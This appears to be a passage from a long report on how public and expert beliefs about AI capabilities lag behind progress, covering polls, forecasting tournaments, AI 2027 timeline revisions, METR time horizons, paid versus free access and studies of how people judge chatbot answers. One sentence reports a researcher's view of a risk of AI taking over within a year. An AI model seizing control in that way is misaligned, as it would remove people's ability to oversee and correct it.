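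These figures measure how much people have heard about AI, so someone who read a great deal about ChatGPT in 2023 and nothing since could truthfully answer "a lot". They also don't show which kind of AI people have heard about. When Pew asked which technology first came to mind at the word "AI", 29% said chatbots or named one, and 8% said robots or science fiction. Pew listed every category that at least 3% of people mentioned, and agents were not among them, although Pew may have counted some mentions of agents under generative AI.

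When a survey asks people to judge "AI" without explaining the term, their answers depend on what they picture. A bookkeeper who pictures a chat window may sensibly say that AI couldn't do the books, which would be right about chatbots but possibly wrong about agents.

Use has grown too, though polls disagree about how far. In May 2026, an Elon University poll found that 65% of US adults had used a large language model in the past week (Rainie and Anderson, 2026, *Human Purpose in Peril*). The poll report compares this with 52% in early 2025, but *Close encounters of the AI kind* (Rainie, 2025) described that 52% as adults who "now use" such models, with no mention of a week. If the 52% included people who used them less than once a week, weekly use has grown by more than 13 points.

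Three months before Elon's poll, Pew found that 51% of adults didn't use chatbots at all. That leaves about half who did, some 16 points below Elon's figure for a single week. At the pace Elon measured, three months would add only about 3 points, so most of the difference must come from the wording or from who answered. A school that wants to know how many parents use chatbots would do better to ask them, since it could find either "half" or "two-thirds" in respectable polls from the same spring. Usage figures also don't measure skill, and only 18% of adults in Pew's survey were very or extremely confident that they could use chatbots well.

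### AI researchers and the public

Academic researchers are a useful second comparison because most aren't hoping for a particular company to succeed. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) surveyed 582 people who had published at leading AI conferences and 825 US adults. Most of the questions were about subjective experience (the capacity to perceive and feel things such as pleasure and pain). The table shows the median probability each group gave.

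| | AI researchers | US public |
|---|---|---|
| AI has subjective experience now (May 2024) | 1% | 5% |
| AI will have it by 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| AI will have it by 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| AI will never have it | 10% | 25% |

Dreksler and colleagues combined each group's answers about when AI will have subjective experience and found no significant difference between the two groups, though the public was more inclined to think it never will. Both groups were only somewhat sure of their forecasts, to about the same degree. Nobody can check whether either group is right, because scientists don't agree on how to detect subjective experience.

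In their survey, Dreksler and colleagues also asked whether AI could reach human-level performance at various tasks without any subjective experience. A majority of the public thought it would need such experience to work as a therapist, a judge or an author of complex books. This view did not have majority support among researchers for any task on the list.

This could lead someone to underrate AI for a reason unrelated to old evidence. If a person believes that AI feels nothing and that a judge must be able to feel, it follows that AI can't do a judge's work. Keeping up with new models wouldn't change that belief, because it never depended on how any model performed. But some respondents may have meant that only someone who can feel should pass sentence, even if AI could write sound judgments. That view is about who should have the job, so new models can't make it outdated.

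People can similarly mistake attitudes for beliefs about capability. In a September 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, Pew's Eileen Yam discussed surveys that show a "night and day" gap between a wary public and optimistic AI insiders. Fear of AI often goes with a high opinion of what it can do, so this gap doesn't necessarily mean that the public misunderstands the technology, though people sometimes read it that way. In the Public Record survey, 64% worried that AI would take jobs, which few people would do if they thought it was useless.

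### Asking the same question again

A single survey can show that people are wrong on a given date, but pollsters have to repeat a question after AI has changed to measure how quickly beliefs go out of date. Morning Consult repeated questions from its first survey about five weeks later, polling 7,613 US adults from 17 to 24 September 2026. Park reports that the implied growth rate rose only slightly, from 5.4% to 5.6%. The largest change was in the share who expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, which rose from 39% to 44%.

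With several thousand people in each survey, chance alone would rarely produce a rise of five points on one question. But this was the largest change among many questions, which makes it slightly weaker evidence of a real shift, and the kind of person who volunteers for an online panel can also vary from month to month. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra between the two surveys, which might have changed some minds, but nothing in the data connects the release to the rise. The rise brought the public's answers closer to those of Anthropic's staff, but it won't be clear before 2030 whether it also made the public's answers more accurate.

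Repeating questions about the present would be more useful, because the answers can be compared with test results from the same period. Anthropic treats the Public Record's 2025 results as a baseline and plans to repeat the survey regularly. If METR's latest doubling time has held, the length of software task that AI can complete has grown about tenfold since then. If the public's ratings for software work stayed the same in the next round, that would be evidence that public beliefs lag behind AI's abilities. Unchanged ratings for customer service would be weaker evidence, unless tests showed that AI had improved at that too.

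All of these results describe Americans, and an official in Kenya or Poland has little reason to assume they apply there. Anthropic intends to extend the Public Record to other countries. In September 2026, 23,075 people from 146 countries took a short version of the expectations survey on Anthropic's website within 48 hours, but people who seek out an AI company's economic scenarios are not a representative sample of any country.

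Poll questions about what AI will be able to do can go out of date. YouGov's *Do you think AI will be able to solve math problems* (2026) asked Americans on 21 November 2026 whether AI will manage problems that the best human mathematicians can't. The disproof of the Erdős conjecture was already six months old, so "no" was wrong, while a "yes" could come from someone who knew about the disproof or from someone who expected such a thing in 2040. Keeping that wording makes the results comparable from year to year but less and less useful for measuring who has kept up, while asking what AI has already done would make new results hard to compare with old ones. A pollster could give half the sample the old wording and half the new, much as Sacher and colleagues asked half of their US sample about 2027 and the other half about 2030.

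## How quickly forecasts of AI progress go out of date

Nobody can yet tell whether the 39% of US adults who expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 were right, but many older forecasts can now be checked, because several groups have asked people since 2019 to put numbers and dates on AI progress. Most respondents were AI specialists or practised forecasters, who had more time and better information than a head teacher or a town councillor has. If their forecasts go out of date within months, plans that other people base on them will too.

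### Forecasts from before ChatGPT

In 2019 the foundation Open Philanthropy commissioned a tournament on AI progress from Metaculus, a website that combines its users' predictions into one forecast per question. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had clear answers, and Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, checked whether the combined forecasts had overestimated or underestimated progress. Overall they did neither, but only because underestimates of progress on benchmarks offset overestimates of growth in computing power and in the number of research papers.

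The overestimates are weaker evidence about AI than they look, because some of the computing questions concerned the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which, as Prieto points out, mostly run scientific simulations. But when forecasts overestimated progress, they usually did so by a wide margin. Outcomes fell below the forecast's 10th percentile more often than they fell between the 10th percentile and the median, although with well-calibrated forecasts they would fall between the two four times as often as below both.

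A forecast can also fail because one input is wrong. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra built a model of when AI would transform the economy. According to a later review by the blogger Scott Alexander, quoted in a comment under *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Cotra was close on how much companies would spend and how much computing power a dollar would buy. But the model assumed algorithms would become 30% more efficient each year, and the real figure was about 200%. Over five years, 30% annual growth multiplies efficiency by less than 4, while 200% multiplies it by more than 240. The 30% figure came mainly from one study of image recognition.

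In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Its 169 participants were experts in the subjects covered and superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate forecasts across many subjects). Of the 172 questions, 38 now have answers. The table shows the probability each group gave to AI developments that later occurred, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

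| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions from many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Events that a good forecaster rates at 2.3% still happen about one time in 43, so the olympiad result alone would prove little. But all four outcomes were surprises in the same direction. They probably reflect one large mistake rather than four, because each depended on how fast language models would improve. The tournament ended before ChatGPT came out, so the participants had seen much less of what such models could do than anyone with a phone could see a year later.

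The same superforecasters and experts expected far too much from climate technology, so they weren't simply cautious about new technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air in 2024 was 32 times the real amount, and the experts' was 60 times.

Across all 38 questions, individual participants did no better than two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other continuing the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's answers improved accuracy a lot, but there was no sign that it beat the trend line. Many of the questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and both rules do well on those, so this result is weaker evidence of poor forecasting than it seems. It also doesn't show that a trend line would have predicted the olympiad gold. A comparison group of educated members of the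 public would have ranked around the bottom 3% of the participants.

### The forecasts for 2025

In December 2024 the website AI Digest began asking people to forecast AI progress in 2025. Epoch AI helped analyse the answers of the 421 people who took part.

| Question | Starting figure | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (open-ended machine-learning problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
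| SWE-bench Verified (real software faults to fix) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer desktop) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

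These forecasters correctly expected benchmark scores to rise sharply. Their main error was on Cybench, and the comments they left with their forecasts suggest two reasons. Some described how hard the test was instead of extending the trend in its scores. Others thought AI companies would not publish strong hacking results because doing so would bring scrutiny.

Forecasters did worse on questions that weren't about benchmarks. They underestimated revenue by nearly half and expected three times as much public concern as there was. They gave only a 30% chance to OpenAI raising its own risk rating from medium to high for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but OpenAI did raise it.

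AI Digest found the 421 forecasters mostly through its newsletter and its posts on X. About three-quarters said they had worked on or studied AI, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Few groups would be more inclined to expect fast progress, so it is more surprising that they underestimated AI revenue. Those who expected such machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later.

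Cotra came third out of the 421 forecasters. On her blog, Planned Obsolescence, she wrote that she had overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark except FrontierMath. She also reported that she had forecast revenue of about $17 billion, which was far too low.

### Forecasts that were too fast

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had found the arguments for very fast progress in 2025 reasonably compelling. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) explained that such progress might have meant a 50% time horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5, which had just been released, had a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Greenblatt concluded that progress that year had been perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, without any very large jumps. If METR's central estimate is right, Claude Opus 4.6 passed eight hours in February 2026, about half a year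 later than in the fast scenario.

*AI 2027*, published by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues in April 2025, is the best-known fast forecast, a month-by-month scenario of AI progress up to superintelligence. The authors considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their medians, the dates they thought AI was as likely to beat as to miss, were later. Daniel Kokotajlo's had already slipped from 2027 to 2028 during the writing, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, in which Alexander suggests that readers treat the scenario as among the fastest fifth of possible futures. Many readers nevertheless took the title as the predicted date, and in November 2025 the authors added a note to the website to clear this up.

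In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, compared it with events in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. They estimated that the measurable quantities had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace, so ten months of progress in the scenario took about fifteen in reality. With more data they raised this to about 75% in July, and by August their group put it at 70–90%. The predicted pace was too fast, but the gap between it and the actual pace may have been narrowing.

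This average combines very different results. Second Thoughts, a blog about AI, noted that the speed-up programmers get from AI was only 17% of the predicted value in the February grading. Revenue was at 80% and later overtook the prediction. The prediction for the length of real-world research tasks that AI can manage looks furthest off. Using data that OpenAI and Google published about their own work, Naam calculates that the scenario's task lengths at 80% reliability were more than 110 times too long.

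The scenario also had the Chinese government merging the country's AI projects by mid-2026, which doesn't seem to have happened. Its biggest numerical error, by its authors' account, was overestimating how much AI would occupy the public's attention. The AI Digest forecasters had made the same mistake about 2025, which suggests that people who think about AI all day overestimate how much others think about it.

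### A panel that answers again and again

The Forecasting Research Institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which has surveyed the same people repeatedly since June 2025, whereas forecasters in a tournament answer its questions once. The panel has more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the US public. Most of the public group had been especially engaged in earlier studies, and weighting their answers to match the US population probably can't correct for that.

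One of the panel's forecasts went out of date within weeks. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, LEAP asked experts to forecast the best score AI would reach on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming problems. The median forecast was 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

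However, the test had only 15 problems, as a reader pointed out in a comment, so GPT-5.2's score of 33% means it solved five. The four best earlier models had solved one each, but not all the same one, and together they had solved three. GPT-5.2 therefore did much better than any single earlier model but solved only two more problems than the four combined. The forecast was still wrong, but by less than it seems from the percentages.

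In spring 2026, LEAP repeated a question from its first survey about how important AI will be in 2040 compared with earlier technologies. Panelists answered on a scale where level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the average levels they expected.

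| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The public's forecasts barely changed in nine months, and their distance from the superforecasters' doubled, from 0.32 to 0.64. Non-specialists revising more slowly could explain this, but so could specialists overreacting to exciting developments over the winter, and nobody can tell which is right before 2040. The averages also hide large individual changes, with 15% of participants raising their forecasts by more than one level and 11% lowering theirs by more than one.

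The same survey asked about time horizons, which are easier to check. When it opened on 20 April, the longest 80% horizon METR had measured was 1.5 hours.

| Median forecast | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest 80% horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Year in which the 80% horizon reaches 8 hours | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |

On 8 May, while people were still submitting forecasts, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model, with a time horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes. That exceeded the public's year-end forecast after 18 days and came within half an hour of the other two forecasts.

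The horizon is probably now well beyond all three. Faisal reports that METR's November update put GPT-6 Astra's horizon at about a work week, but doesn't give the success rate. If that is the 50% horizon, and the 80% horizon is between a fifth and a sixth as long, as it was for GPT-5, Astra's 80% horizon is around 7 hours. Starting from Mythos's horizon in May and doubling it every 3.6 months also gives roughly 7 hours for early September, when Astra came out. Both estimates are rough, because the ratio can vary between models and METR changed its tasks in between. But they are about twice what the specialists expected for the end of the year, and close to the eight hours that the median expert expected for 2030.

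### Cotra's forecast for 2026

On 14 January 2026 Cotra forecast that the longest 50% time horizon METR reported by the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a most likely range of 15 to about 40. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, and horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year since 2019. That trend would give somewhat under 20 hours by December, but she chose a higher figure because there were signs that the pace had picked up.

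Seven weeks later, Cotra called the forecast much too conservative. Opus 4.6 had come out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. She didn't trust that number much because its error range was enormous, so she looked at the individual tasks. METR had 19 tasks that it thought would take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and four reliably. With ten months of the year left, she no longer found it plausible that AI agents would fail half of the 24-hour tasks in December, and she raised her guess for the horizon to over 100 hours.

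The first forecast was too low, since GPT-6 Astra reached about a work week. The second may be too high. Starting from 40 hours in September, a doubling time of 3.6 months gives 100 hours only in late January 2027, though the models released in November could be ahead of that trend. Her forecast for Epoch AI's Capabilities Index was also too low. She expected a top score of 169 at the end of the year, but Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 on 9 November.

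She had also named ten concrete tasks in January, five that she thought AI would probably manage by the end of the year and five that it probably wouldn't. In August, Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) scored them early:

- In mathematics AI was well ahead. Several systems got full marks at the July olympiad, and AI had settled more than a dozen open research questions, though people doubted that it could write up the results well enough for a top journal.
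- Claude models had finished two Pokémon games, which she had counted as likely by December.
- Video was roughly on schedule.
- AI may have been able to organize a child's birthday party, but she found no case of one doing it from start to finish.
- A wedding with 100 guests was still far off.

One forecaster estimated that milestones were arriving 30–50% sooner overall than she had predicted, although people she respected had told her in January that her predictions were too bold. She cautions against reading too much into this because she chose the tasks partly for being easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI.

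### Five changes of mind at the AI Futures Project

Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland belong to the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, and the group keeps its old forecasts online. The milestones have changed between forecasts. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI speeds up its own improvement. The Automated Coder is the point at which an AI company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones, and the superhuman coder is a slightly stronger version. The Superhuman AI Researcher applies the same idea to a company's whole research staff. The table gives each person's median date.

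| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2024 | Intelligence explosion | 2027 | |
| April 2025 | Intelligence explosion | 2028 | |
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder | | 2030 |
| Around New Year 2026 | Automated Coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | end of 2028 | |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

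Kokotajlo and Lifland both moved their forecasts later during 2025. Kokotajlo's moved by more than a year, if one treats the automation of coding as the start of the intelligence explosion, as *AI 2027* does. Lifland's moved by about two years, even though the new milestone was a little easier. Someone who heard in spring 2025 that the two men expected all this within two or three years, and never checked again, had a date that was too early by the men's own forecasts at the end of 2025. By the end of 2026, that date may have been about right again by their forecasts.

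In April 2026 the forecast dates moved earlier, by about a year and a half in each case. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) gave several reasons in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, and two of them changed the inputs most. New measurements led them to shorten their assumed doubling time for the time horizon from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5. Kokotajlo was also so impressed by Opus 4.6 that, on his own judgement, he cut the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one.

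The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) reported almost no change and slightly more confidence. The group now had three ways to forecast the Automated Coder, based on time horizons, programmers' speed-up and company revenue. Kokotajlo was struck that all three gave basically the same answer, but he had chosen the inputs for each himself. According to a footnote, the forecasters may also have leaned unconsciously towards their existing views.

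One forecast of AI progress was obsolete within twelve weeks. METR had estimated that AI progress inside Anthropic was running at about twice its historical rate, and that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculated that this meant a 1.7-times speed-up from AI alone. Even Kokotajlo's version of the group's model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. The whole group now thought the Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed development.

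The group's model had given the result less than a 4% chance, so either the model or the measurement was wrong. The group concluded that the model was wrong, but couldn't say with any confidence where. It wrote quickly because it thought the matter was urgent, and warned that the modelling might contain errors. Its simpler calculations gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028, so more than one formula supports the general direction, but the forecast relies heavily on a single report that outsiders can't fully check.

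Others revised their views in the same weeks. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030 and that Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, sees a risk of AI taking over within a year. They were largely reacting to the same document, so many of these forecasts will go out of date together if METR's estimate turns out to be wrong. A newspaper reader could easily think that several experts had reached the same conclusion independently. Mowshowitz also has a section on the many sceptics.

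### Old figures and old trends

A forecast can be wrong because it starts from an old figure or because it misjudges the pace of change. The AI Digest revenue forecast had both problems. The survey gave the companies' annualized revenue as $4.7 billion, but OpenAI's part of that figure dated from August 2024, and Epoch AI puts the total at the end of that year at about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was $16 billion, 3.4 times the survey's figure. The same growth from $6.4 billion would have led to about $22 billion, closing two-fifths of the gap between the forecast and the actual $30.4 billion. The rest of the gap arose because revenue grew 4.8-fold in a year, faster than the forecast implied.

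New information can also arrive just after a forecast is made. About a week after Cotra entered her forecasts for 2025, OpenAI announced its o3 model, which raised the best score on FrontierMath from 2% to 24%. The announcement also makes the group's near-perfect median of 40% harder to interpret, because AI Digest updated the starting figures some weeks after the survey opened. Some of the 421 respondents were therefore predicting a rise from 2% and others a rise from 24%.

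The LEAP survey gave its panelists the current 80% horizon in April 2026. Starting from 1.5 hours on 20 April and doubling every seven months gives 3.4 hours at the end of December, exactly the median expert's forecast. A doubling time of four months, which Kokotajlo had publicly adopted less than three weeks earlier, gives 6.4 hours. The experts may have reached their forecast another way, but if they used the older seven-month trend, their starting point was current and their estimate of the pace was about a year out of date.

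Their longer forecast is odder because it implies a sudden slowdown. The median expert expected the horizon to more than double in the eight months to December, reaching 3.4 hours, and then to take at least three more years to reach 8 hours, which is little more than one further doubling. The public's medians imply one doubling in eight months, then about ten years for the next one and a half. These medians come from separate questions, so perhaps no single person believed both. A shortage of chips or electricity could also be a good reason to expect a slowdown, but one this large would be a sharp break in a trend that had held since 2019.

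### Who took part, and what they had to predict

Nearly everyone in these studies had volunteered to think about the future, and many had a professional interest in AI. The two public samples come closest to ordinary non-specialists, and both made worse forecasts or expected less progress. But one sample consisted of educated people and the other of practised survey-takers, so the average non-specialist is probably even further behind, though no forecasting record tests this directly.

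The choice of questions matters as much. A tournament needs questions with clear answers, which favours benchmarks, and forecasters of benchmark scores can usually extend a run of past scores. That may be why the AI Digest group did well on benchmarks and badly on revenue and public opinion, for which it had less data. The underestimates in these records come mostly from tests that a program can mark, plus company revenue, which is a reason not to conclude that specialists underestimate AI in general. *AI 2027* was much too fast in its forecast of how much AI would speed up programmers' work. A school office or a planning department depends more on forecasts of how AI changes work than on those of olympiad medals, but there are far fewer forecasts about work to check.

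A good record on short forecasts also doesn't identify the people to trust about the distant future. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 settled questions with their views on catastrophic risks by 2100, and found almost no relationship. The next large batch of questions is due to be settled in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. In 2022, superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

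## What people learn from using AI themselves

Few head teachers or town councillors follow forecasting tournaments, but many have tried a chatbot, and that probably shaped their view of AI more than any forecast did. Trying AI may not correct an outdated belief, though, because someone who uses a two-year-old model today sees only what AI could do two years ago.

### Old models behind new conversations

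In April 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led AI work at Tesla, posted about why people disagree so much about what AI can do. He thought many people had tried free ChatGPT at some point in the previous year and judged AI by it. They laughed at its oddities, and at viral videos in which Advanced Voice Mode, the version of ChatGPT that people talk to aloud, answered badly when asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash. Meanwhile, people using OpenAI's most expensive coding agent saw it work alone for an hour and reorganize an entire program, or find and exploit security holes. Karpathy thought both groups were correctly describing what they saw, but were using different products.

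Willison (2026), a programmer who quoted the post on his blog, explained that the voice mode ran on an old model. When users asked for its training cutoff (the date after which a model's training data contains little or nothing), it gave April 2024, which dated it to the time of GPT-4o. Willison suspected that few people knew this, since it seems natural that the AI you can talk to would be the smartest. Even at METR's old doubling time of seven months, the length of task that the best models could manage would have grown about elevenfold in the two years after that cutoff. Models sometimes get their own cutoff wrong, and OpenAI may have replaced the voice model since April 2026, so this example needs checking before anyone repeats it.

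On 10 August OpenAI removed the limit on text chats for free ChatGPT users, gave them a newer default model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and added a "Think" button for slower, deeper reasoning, according to *ChatGPT付费用户5000万多吗？* (2026), an article on the Chinese web portal 新浪网. If that is right, the gap Karpathy described in April has narrowed for typed questions, and the belief that free ChatGPT is hopelessly behind also needs checking. Free users still have to press the button to get the deeper reasoning.

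### How many people pay

Axios' *Haves, have-nots and know-nots*, from July 2026, sorts people into free users, paid users, power users, preview users and insiders who test systems unavailable to everyone else. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, began as a preview for selected partners. Users can also lose access to a model, as when US export controls took Anthropic's Claude Fable offline worldwide for nearly three weeks in June. Even a paying customer who tried Claude that month may have judged a weaker model.

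Most people are in the first group. OpenAI said on 2 December that ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users and more than 100 million paying subscribers, so roughly one user in twelve was paying (Faisal, 2026, *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*). In February the company counted 900 million users and 50 million subscribers, excluding those on business plans. DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* puts paying business users that month at more than 9 million. With them included, about one user in fifteen was paying in February, and the number of payers has since grown by about 70%.

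The share of American households that pay is smaller still. Bank of America's transaction data showed that about 3% of its customers were paying for AI in February, only a tenth more than a year earlier, according to Michigan Public (2026). PNC, another bank, puts the share at about 2% but the growth at 155%, according to CBS News' *Here's who is spending money on AI subscriptions*. The banks have different customers and may count different services, so it isn't clear how fast the number is growing. Neither bank's data includes subscriptions that an employer or a university pays for.

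Households that pay for AI are mostly young or earn more than $125,000 a year, according to Bank of America Institute's *Not quite mAInstream*. If a school asks parents what they think of ChatGPT, richer and poorer families are therefore likely to describe different versions of it.

People who use agents are harder to count. Axios calls the people who run coding agents a fraction of the fraction who pay. OpenAI launched agents called dots for office and household tasks in late September, for paying users only, and extended them to its Plus plan worldwide on 2 December (OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*). At most about one in twelve ChatGPT users can therefore have a dot, and many of these users have had one for only a few days. The journalist Casey Newton's dot helped fill in an insurance broker's form by finding the lease, looking things up on city websites and checking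 budget documents, according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026).

Price isn't the only barrier to using agents. Meta's agent, Muse, is free, but it takes a lot of trust to give an agent access to one's email and bank details. The range of prices is widening, though. *OpenAI unveils 'dots' to rival to Meta's Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reported a new ChatGPT plan at $500 a month, compared with $200 for the earlier plan.

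### Questions that older models already answered well

Michigan Public interviewed a subscriber who pays $40 a month for two chatbots but thinks free AI is good enough for most people. That is probably true for the questions most people ask. In Pew Research Center's February survey (2026), looking for information was the most common use of chatbots, and 38% of employed adults used them for tasks at work. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, a study of its own usage data from September 2025, also found that most conversations were about everyday tasks.

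Chatbots were already good at many of these tasks two years ago, which leaves little room for visible improvement. Suppose someone asks 20 questions a week, and the share of satisfactory answers has risen from 95% to 98%. The model now makes less than half as many mistakes, but the user could easily miss the change from one bad answer a week to one every two and a half weeks. Over the same period, agents may have progressed from programming tasks that would take a person an afternoon to ones that would take a week, but this user has no reason to give an agent such work.

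Karpathy's second explanation was that progress has been uneven. Programming and mathematics suit reinforcement learning, and companies will pay more for gains there, so AI developers put more people on them. Search, writing and advice improved less. On this account, someone who says that ChatGPT hasn't changed much for them may be right, but would be wrong to conclude that it hasn't changed much for anyone.

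People may also use AI for easy tasks more often than they realise. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) reports experiments that compared how people said they would do a task with how they did it. Almost nobody said they would use AI to find another word for "enjoy" or to work out what day comes two days after Monday, but 54% used it for the synonym and 21% for the day. The difference between intention and behaviour was statistically significant for 8 of the 12 easy tasks but only 3 of the 12 difficult ones. So a person who remembers testing AI on a tricky contract may have formed much of their impression from questions too easy to show what it can do.

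Some evidence points the other way. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) found that users on individual plans take on a broader range of tasks over time. This would bring them closer to the areas where AI has improved most, unless the added tasks are everyday ones such as finding recipes and planning holidays.

### Guessing from one answer

Nobody can try an AI system on everything, so people guess from a few answers how it would handle other questions. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, measured how people make these guesses. They paid people recruited online to estimate how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. Each person then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise the estimate. The survey, which did not name the models, collected 18,972 such judgments, with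 questions from 79 sets of test tasks in subjects such as law, mathematics and logic.

People generalise selectively from an AI's answers. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the answer to one didn't change anyone's expectations about the other. A correct answer about a television comedy, for example, didn't affect what people expected in arithmetic. The researchers therefore used an algorithm to find pairs where people did revise their expectations, and trained a small language model to predict these revisions. It estimated a 46% chance that a person would revise after seeing a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one.

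They then compared these expectations with the real answers of eight models: Alpaca, Mistral Instruct, StripedHyena Nous, three sizes of Llama-2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. For each question they calculated

score = y·b + α(1 − y)(1 − b)

Here b is the probability the person assigns to the model answering correctly, and y is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. The person earns points for trusting right answers and for distrusting wrong ones, and α sets how much distrusting wrong answers counts relative to trusting right ones. When α is 1, using the model makes sense if it is more than 50% likely to be right. When α is 99, that threshold is 99%, as it might be for medical advice. The table gives average scores for four of the models, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

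| Model | 50% threshold | 90% threshold | 99% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 ranked first of the eight models when mistakes mattered little and last when they mattered a great deal. Vafa and colleagues conclude that stronger models can create false confidence. People trust a model more when it gets more of the first questions right, and some of that trust carries over to questions it then gets wrong. The large version of Llama-2, for instance, correctly tracked which player had which position in a football match, then failed on an almost identical problem.

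The differences in the last column are small, though, and come from 500 sampled pairs of questions, so the ranking there is somewhat uncertain. At a 99% threshold, nearly the whole score depends on wrong answers, so a score of about 0.38 means that when an answer was wrong, people would have put the chance of it being right at roughly 60%. This held for both the weakest and the strongest model, so seeing one earlier answer had helped people very little in predicting where a model would fail.

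All eight models are now obsolete, and newer ones answer more than 90% of the questions correctly on the larger of the two benchmarks the survey drew on, so the scores don't apply to 2026. How people generalise may have changed less, but it could have changed too. Vafa and colleagues recommend collecting such judgments repeatedly as people get to know the technology.

### Judging AI by what is hard for people

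A teacher will suspect cheating if a pupil who fails at long division claims to have solved a calculus problem, because anyone who can do calculus can do long division. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) tested whether people reason the same way about AI, and whether that reasoning works. They collected 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test and had an average of about 40 adults attempt each one. They measured a problem's difficulty for humans by the share who got it wrong. Then they gave each problem once to ChatGPT, using the version that ran on GPT-3.5 in August 2023.

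ChatGPT solved more than 82% of the problems, compared with about 70% for the average adult. But it failed on roughly a fifth of the problems at every level of difficulty, including those that nearly every adult solved. How hard people found a problem explained only about 0.2% of the variation in ChatGPT's results.

Dreyfuss and Raux asked other participants to predict how either a randomly chosen person or ChatGPT would do. Their theory was that people partly substitute human difficulty for the difficulty they can't observe:

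perceived difficulty = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × difficulty for AI

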